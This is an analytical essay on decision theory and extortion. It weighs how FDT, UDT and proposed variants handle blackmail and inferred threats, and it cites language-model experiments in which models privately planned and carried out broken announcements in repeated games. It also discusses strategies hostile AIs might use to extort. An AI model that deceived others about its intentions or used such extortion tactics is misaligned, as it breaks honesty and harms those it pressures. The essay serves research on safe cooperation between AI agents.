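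A threatener that expects its target to give in may not want clashes to be less destructive. DiGiovanni discusses a proposal of Yudkowsky's in which two agents that disagree make offers instead of fighting. Each agent's successive offers are progressively worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until the offers meet. In DiGiovanni's example, a hostile AI called Clippy is very confident that a friendly AI will back down without a fight. Clippy rejects the procedure because it reasons that the friendly AI would then have less to fear from a disagreement and would demand more. An extortionist could reason the same way about anything that made refusal less harmful to its targets.

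### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence about u would be how often threateners target agents they know will refuse. Among humans, one could compare how often kidnappers or hackers target organisations known never to pay with how often they target similar organisations that do. The comparison would have to allow for attackers who hadn't heard of the policy or didn't believe it. Nobody can make this comparison for distant agents, so a target can estimate their behaviour only by reasoning about what kinds of minds are likely to exist.

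Experiments with current AI systems bear on some of the formula's assumptions, including the assumption that threateners do what they announce. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier language models play six repeated games over ten rounds. In each round, the models stated a private intention, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model broke its word, its private intention usually showed that it had planned to, in over 90% of cases under the conditions with the most deception. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. If threats work like other announcements, a target can't learn e from a threatener's general behavior and needs to know how the threatener behaves in this kind of conflict.

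Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, and that the resulting payoff gaps lasted through all ten rounds. Such a mismatch could be disastrous in the threat game. A target that treats announcements as cheap talk might refuse because it expects the threatener to back down, even though the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat.

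Another assumption is that the threatener can predict its target accurately. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* describes a method for forecasting how a model will act in new strategic situations after seeing it in only five to ten. Its forecasts explained 51% of the variation in behaviour on average, and up to 70%. That is good for so little data, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Even if a threatener wanted to leave refusers alone, with forecasts of this quality it would almost certainly threaten at least one refuser in a thousand by mistake, which is enough to make paying the better policy in the $1,000,000 case.

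In the same experiments, models cooperated as readily with a stranger whose policy was correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. They seem to respond to the correlation rather than to identity, and an agent would have to reason in roughly this way to take an inferred threat seriously. Model families varied widely, and some reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

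*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), a research note on work by Tim Chan, studies acausal interactions between agents whose interests are partly shared and partly opposed. A commenter took the work to show that some models are inclined towards superrationality, which means assuming that others who reason alike will make the same choice, and choosing accordingly. The commenter said this seems to help models avoid defecting against identical copies, but that cooperation between different models requires further and possibly quite advanced abilities. Without those abilities, the commenter argued, a model that simply expects others to reason as it does could be exploited. The commenter saw some evidence that GPT-5, the note's main example, had this weakness.

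A target would make the same mistake if it refused because it assumed that threateners also considered threats pointless. A threatener could make it too, by assuming that every target would think it sensible to give in. An inclination to reason about distant agents is therefore poor evidence that threateners will adapt to their targets. The important questions are whether an agent can tell which others really reason as it does, and what it does about those that don't.

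The risk of extortion also depends on which decision theories become common, since a CDT threatener has no reason to carry out an inferred threat. Defenders of FDT often expect competition to favour their theory because its followers end up with more. DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to one-boxing, sees no clear pressure towards FDT, since CDT agents can commit in advance where it helps. He also cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, some reinforcement learning methods can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

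A more recent experiment suggests the same thing. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6, a language model, by reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. Afterwards the model favored CDT more, even on abstract questions. Training of this kind can weaken reasoning that leads to cooperation and strengthen causal reasoning that leads to defection. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of training, but if the effect is general, fewer of the agents such training produces will make inferred threats or give in to them.

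According to DiGiovanni, competition favours agents whose observers respond in ways that benefit them. A kidnapper who always carries out his threats may be such an agent, because future victims hear about him and his ransoms pay for the next kidnapping. The distant extortionist is not, because if a target spends $1,000 on the extortionist's project, nothing from that spending can ever reach the extortionist to make it richer or more numerous. Competition for resources could therefore produce unconditional threateners among agents that meet, but it gives much less reason to expect them among agents that never do. Some might still exist if agents that had learnt to punish refusal in ordinary conflicts kept doing so where it brought them nothing. DiGiovanni allows that habits can generalise in this way, but he expects selection to work against them where they put an agent at a disadvantage.

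## Whether the theories can keep the refusal and lose the exposure

If few distant agents punish refusal, an agent loses little by ignoring inferred threats. CDT agents already ignore them, but they pay blackmailers. FDT agents refuse blackmailers who predict them well, but they give in to some inferred threats. Several proposals for amending FDT and UDT might let an agent refuse both kinds of threat, and they can be tested against two threateners. The first is a blackmailer who sends a letter demanding $1,000 and threatening $1,000,000 in damage, but only to targets she perfectly predicts will pay. The second is a distant agent that makes the same demand without a letter, predicts the target's response with 99% accuracy and punishes every refusal it predicts.

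An agent that refuses both loses nothing to the blackmailer, but if the distant agent exists, the refuser loses $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for paying. If the distant agent probably doesn't exist, an FDT agent refuses, because paying is the better policy only when r × e is above about one in 980. A rule for ignoring inferred threats therefore matters only when the expected losses favour paying. An agent might still want such a rule, because a threatener can always make the expected losses favour paying by threatening more damage, and because threateners that want money have less reason to become unconditional if nobody pays them.

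### Pragmatic FDT

The decision theorist who recast Bomb as a ransomware attack in 2026 also proposed a version of FDT called pragmatic FDT. It is partly an answer to MacAskill's objection that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. A pragmatic FDT agent doesn't need such a fact. It needs only a way of relabelling inputs and outputs that turns its own decision process into the other process. If f is the agent's map from inputs to outputs and φ is the relabelling, the other process matches when it computes

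φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

In other words, one can translate the other process's input into the agent's terms, apply f, and translate the result back. MacAskill's two calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign turns one's output into the other's. A match can also be partial. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a very low offer.

The agent decides in four steps:

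1. It works out what a CDT agent would do and the expected utility of doing it. This is the baseline.
2. It searches the world for processes that probably match its own.
3. For each match, it finds the policy with the highest expected utility, assuming that its choice of policy also settles what the matching process does. It weights this by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as in the baseline.
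4. If any of these policies beats the baseline, it adopts the best one. If none does, it acts as a CDT agent would.

An agent that follows these steps cooperates with its copy. It takes one box when the predictor simulates it, but both boxes when the predictor relies on a gene, because its decision process doesn't match a gene. MacAskill found it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor could reverse an FDT agent's choice. The theory's author accepts the reversal and says it happens at the point where a usable match appears.

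The author also claims that when others try to extort the agent by predicting it, the agent declines to use the match and falls back on CDT. The four steps don't produce this result. A CDT agent that understands its own reasoning refuses the distant agent and expects to lose $990,000, which is the baseline. Because the distant agent's model matches the target's decision process, the best policy is to pay, with an expected loss of $11,000. Paying beats the baseline, so the target pays.

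The agent would refuse if its baseline were more optimistic. Suppose its causal reasoning puts the chance of damage at only 0.5%, for an expected loss of $5,000. Paying then looks worse than the baseline. But the threat's payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem with $1,001,000 subtracted from each. An agent equally optimistic about Newcomb's problem gives box B a 99.5% chance of being full, so it expects $996,000 from taking both boxes and passes up the $990,000 it could expect from taking one. In both problems, the agent's choice switches when the baseline chance of the bad outcome is 1.1%, so an agent that makes the same estimate in both can't take one box and also refuse the distant agent.

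Falling back on CDT would also be a mistake against the blackmailer, because a CDT agent who has received her letter pays. The four steps work better without the fallback. The baseline is a loss of $1,000, the blackmailer's model matches the agent, and she sends no letter if the agent's policy is to refuse, so the agent refuses. This assumes that the agent compares policies without taking the letter's arrival as given. The steps leave that open, but the author's treatment of ransomware depends on this assumption.

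One possible repair is to compare each policy with what would have happened if nobody had modelled the agent. An agent facing extortion would then refuse, because it would have lost nothing without the extortionist's interference, and paying is no improvement on that. It would still take one box in Newcomb's problem, because without the predictor there would be no million to win. It would also still pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because without him it would have died.

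A threatener that foresees this rule can make the damage happen by default. Suppose the distant agent arranges, before it models anyone, for the $1,000,000 to be lost unless it steps in, and then steps in only for targets it predicts will pay. To the target, this looks like an offer of rescue, so it pays. To recognise the extortion, the target would have to work out why the arrangement exists, which is hard when it knows the distant agent only by inference. If it treats every such arrangement as a trick, it also turns down distant agents that would protect something it values in return for a favour.

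The search in step 2 is a better defence of the author's claim. The author lists ways to establish a match, from recognising an exact copy to feeding a process many inputs in the hope of making it diverge. An agent would check a supposed predictor by looking at its record and running randomised trials, which could expose a predictor that only reads a gene. A target can't run trials on a distant threatener that no signal can reach, so it will seldom have good reason to think the threatener's model matches it.

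Whether this protects the target depends on what it does with unlikely matches. If it ignores them entirely, no amount of damage will make it pay. If it merely gives them less weight, as in step 3, extreme damage can still be enough. Let w be the probability of a perfect match and d the baseline probability of damage. The agent then pays when

w × d × D > c

When d is one half, a match with a probability of only 1% is enough at the usual stakes. A firm cut-off avoids this, but it also rules out cooperation with distant agents that the target can't test. It would still allow cooperation with an agent the target has strong reason to believe is its copy, but a threatener that ran such a copy would also pass the cut-off.

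The author also describes an agent that can tell when it is inside a predictor's simulation. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if simulated and both if real. It could similarly pay the distant agent in simulation and keep its $1,000 in reality. A threatener that expected this would stop relying on simulation and reason about the agent's policy instead.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Pragmatic FDT limits which predictions an agent responds to. Open-minded updatelessness instead lets the agent replace the prior it uses to judge its policies, but only when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered.

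In *Open-minded updatelessness*, time 0 is the point from which an updateless agent judges its policies. Whenever something new occurs to the agent, it does two things:

- It adopts the prior that it now thinks it should have had at time 0, had it been aware then of everything it is aware of now.
- It switches to the policy that is best by this prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

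This differs from ordinary updating, in which an agent changes the probabilities of possibilities it already had in mind. An open-minded agent doesn't update in that way when it chooses a policy. A closed-minded agent doesn't either, and it also keeps its policy no matter what new possibilities it thinks of. That can leave it without guidance if, for example, it discovers that an action it planned is impossible.

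The essay illustrates the rule with a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent moves first and predicts her perfectly. A normal opponent swerves if he foresees that Alice will go straight whatever he does. A "crazy" one always goes straight. Alice loses 1 if she swerves while her opponent goes straight, and 10 if they crash. Going straight is her better policy as long as she gives the crazy type a prior probability below 1 in 10. This is the same as the condition for refusing a delivered threat, where the price is 1, the damage is 10, and the crazy opponent is the unconditional threatener.

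Now suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type. A normal opponent can deliberately go straight, which surprises Alice and makes her think of the crazy type for the first time. She then revises her prior. If she now gives that type a probability above one in ten, she swerves and the normal opponent wins.

The blackmailer can do the same to a target that plans to refuse but has never thought about unconditional threateners. When the letter arrives, the target thinks of them. If it assigns equal prior probability to the two kinds, refusing has an expected loss of $500,000, so it pays. The blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter. But if the target had already considered unconditional threateners and put their share at 0.05%, it would not think of anything new when the letter arrived. It would refuse, and the blackmailer would have no reason to write.

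A target is more easily exposed to inferred threats, because they reach it only when it thinks of them. A target that has never thought about distant agents has no plan for them. Once it thinks of one, it works out what probability it should have given that agent at time 0, and it pays if r × e is above one in 980. A closed-minded target would keep its $1,000 and, if the distant agent were real, probably lose the $1,000,000.

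Open-mindedness can also free a target from a threat. Suppose a target complies with a demand because it thinks there is a 1% chance that a distant agent exists who punishes refusal. It then thinks of a second distant agent, equally likely to exist, who would punish compliance just as severely. The two threats cancel out under its revised prior, so it stops complying, whereas a closed-minded target would continue.

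The rule doesn't help with a threatener that the target considered at the start and later ruled out. A survey that finds nothing is ordinary evidence, so the target still judges by its original 1% prior. One of the idea's developers has commented that it was also meant to let agents revise their priors by reflecting on how to set them. The target might then decide that 1% was never reasonable. But it would have to reach that conclusion without relying on the survey, and once it has seen that the region is empty, it may find it hard to tell reflection from hindsight.

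A stricter version of the rule lets the agent revise its policy only if doing so doesn't make the agent exploitable. Under it, Alice goes straight even after she has thought of the crazy type, so a normal opponent gains nothing by startling her. But she crashes if her opponent really is crazy. The essay shows that no rule can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and favours optimality.

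The stricter version wouldn't stop a target from giving in to the distant agent either. It counts a target as exploited only if an adversary does best by making the target aware of something, and the target's revised policy then does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have. If the distant agent punishes every refusal it predicts, giving in does better than refusing, so a target that switches from refusing to giving in doesn't count as exploited.

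If blackmailers learn to surprise open-minded targets, a target that foresees this has a reason to become closed-minded before it meets any blackmailers. The essay allows for this, since one reason it lists why an agent might choose to become closed-minded is that others would treat it differently. The target would then have to commit early, knowing only what had occurred to it so far.

An open-minded agent keeps most of the gains from cooperation. It still pays the driver who rescued it and accepts the friendly version of the coin toss. But its partners have to predict what it might later think of as well as what it plans now. A closed-minded policy may be easier for them to simulate, and therefore a more effective commitment.

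### Intermediate levels of updatelessness

An agent could also set aside only its recent evidence. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a condition of this kind called Eventual Learning. The agent always chooses the policy that looks best by the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. For instance, the agent might always judge policies by what it believed a year ago.

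The essay supports the idea with a case it calls Lizard World. An updateless agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will live among lizards who greatly reward agents for behaving as though they updated. The agent actually lives on Earth, but because of the lizards it refuses offers it would otherwise accept. The lizards could just as easily reward agents for paying blackmailers, and an updateless agent with that prior would then pay a blackmailer on Earth. Hypotheses about worlds the agent doesn't live in can therefore make it pay blackmail it would otherwise refuse, as well as expose it to inferred threats.

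An agent that judges by its year-old beliefs escapes the lizards a year after it learns that it lives on Earth. Likewise, it stops giving in to a threatener a year after ruling that threatener out. But it keeps giving in if the distant agent still seems likely enough to exist, because there is no contrary evidence for it to learn.

This agent also refuses a blackmailer who gives it 24 hours, since its year-old beliefs don't include her letter. But she can get around the delay by setting a deadline two years away. After one year the agent takes the threat as given, and it pays before the second year ends. She can predict this, so she sends the letter. Cooperation has the same time limit. The agent pays a driver on arriving in the city, but nobody can count on it to keep a promise thirty years later if doing so would leave it worse off.

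In an online discussion of how an agent differs from its decision algorithm, a commenter proposed setting the level by what the parties know about each other. The commenter noted that it is unclear what an algorithm already knows and what its policy takes as input. An agent must set aside enough knowledge to coordinate with agents elsewhere, while keeping enough to reach a decision before it runs out of time and memory. The right balance depends on which agents are trying to coordinate.

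In this proposal, the parties use their common knowledge (what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on) to build a simple shared decision procedure, which the commenter calls an adjudicator. Each party decides how much influence over its actions to give the adjudicator, runs it separately, and abides by the result. For twins in a prisoner's dilemma, the adjudicator can select cooperation for both using little more information than the payoffs and the fact that both twins will follow it.

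The blackmailer's target loses $1,000 if it pays and nothing if it never deals with the blackmailer, so it has nothing to gain from an adjudicator and gives the adjudicator no influence. If a letter comes anyway, the target has to fall back on its own decision theory, and a CDT agent would still pay. The proposal therefore preserves the refusal only in agents that would have refused without it. It also doesn't settle what to do about the distant agent, since that agent carries out its threat whether or not the target agrees to share a procedure with it.

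Common knowledge is a particularly bad starting point for dealing with a threatener that probably doesn't exist, because any common knowledge the target shares with the threatener includes the threatener's existence. A target that started from common knowledge would ignore its empty survey completely and do worse than one with a 1% prior. It can avoid this by using all its evidence to decide whether to give an adjudicator any influence, and setting evidence aside only afterwards. But then it will also turn down the friendly coin toss if it learns of that offer only after seeing tails.

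The commenter thinks that agents could avoid commitment races by agreeing to follow adjudicators before anyone knows what the adjudicators will compute. That works if both sides want an agreement. An extortionist that expects to do better without an agreement can settle on its demand before it learns anything about the target, so that the target's refusal never becomes common knowledge.

### Choosing what to ignore

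Each of these rules leaves the agent open to some threatener that foresees it, and there is a general reason to expect this. As Soto argues about commitment races, an agent has to choose its rule before it knows whom it will face, because otherwise others could steer the choice. It therefore commits under a prior that may be wrong.

Soto made this objection to open-mindedness in the comments on the Lizard World essay, arguing that an agent can't tell in advance, for every possible environment, which updates are safe. Others might punish the agent even for revising its view of which prior it endorses. The blackmailer who startles her target takes advantage of this.

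Demski, who wrote the essay, replied that he was comfortable assuming that such punishment doesn't happen to get clean theoretical results, provided the theory still behaved reasonably when the assumption failed. He also thought an agent could gain something from both approaches by accepting an updateless bargain a limited number of times. Soto answered that the agent still has to choose between them in any single decision.

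An agent could limit its losses to inferred threats in a similar way, by capping the total it will ever pay. With a cap of $5,000, the predictor who comes back every week about the same coin toss would collect five payments in the first year instead of fifty-two. A threatener that knew about the cap would try to collect before anyone else did. The agent would still be exposed, but it could lose no more than the cap by paying.

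Demski's essay contains a stronger answer to the general argument. Suppose people are building an AI system that will choose policies by a prior, and they have narrowed their own prior to two candidates. If the system gave each candidate equal weight, the result would be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. The builders would want it to find out which prior was theirs and use that one. An agent that isn't sure what its own prior should be is in the same position, so it too has a reason to keep learning.

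Soto's objection also applies to full updatelessness, because a fully updateless agent commits itself under a prior that may be wrong. An agent that always updates also chooses what to ignore, since it gives no weight to worlds it has ruled out. The objection therefore shows that no rule is safe under every prior, but it doesn't favour one rule over another. Choosing between rules has to depend on which threateners an agent is likely to meet and which mistakes would harm it most. Soto draws a similar conclusion and recommends studying which updates are safe given the priors people actually have and the world they live in.

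A defender of full updatelessness might still say that any agent that updates would want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski points out that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would keep its own theory. One commenter suspects that it wouldn't, because an agent's later decisions may correlate with different things than its earlier ones do. For example, a person's decision about how to program an AI system probably correlates mostly with the decisions of other evolved creatures, while the system's decisions a thousand years later might correlate mostly with those of other advanced systems. The earlier agent may not want its successor to act on correlations that the earlier agent can't use. Demski thinks a suitable assumption could rule out such cases, but the commenter doubts that the assumption usually holds in practice.

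### Changing what a threat can damage

An agent can change what its refusals put at risk instead of changing what it ignores. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, studies a method of this kind called a surrogate goal. The agent designs a successor that cares slightly more about something new than about the original goal. For example, the successor might mind the destruction of a worthless statue slightly more than the loss of $1,000,000. Threateners then have a reason to threaten the statue, and if one destroys it, the original agent loses nothing it valued.

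The successor is meant to give in exactly as often as it would have without the surrogate, so a threatener that wants payment loses nothing by switching targets. The method therefore doesn't make a successor refuse when it would otherwise have paid. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatened a successor that refuses, she would destroy only the statue. A successor that pays the distant agent still loses $1,000. If it refuses, it benefits from the surrogate only if the distant agent models the successor, can reach something like the statue, and doesn't simply want to hurt the original agent.

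The protection may also tempt an agent to bargain more boldly, since its refusals now put less at risk. Threateners that foresaw this would have a reason to keep threatening the original goal. The Center therefore looks for conditions under which the other side would accept a surrogate goal. One possible condition is that the agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had declined. The Center also thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, when it may still know very little about the threateners it will face.
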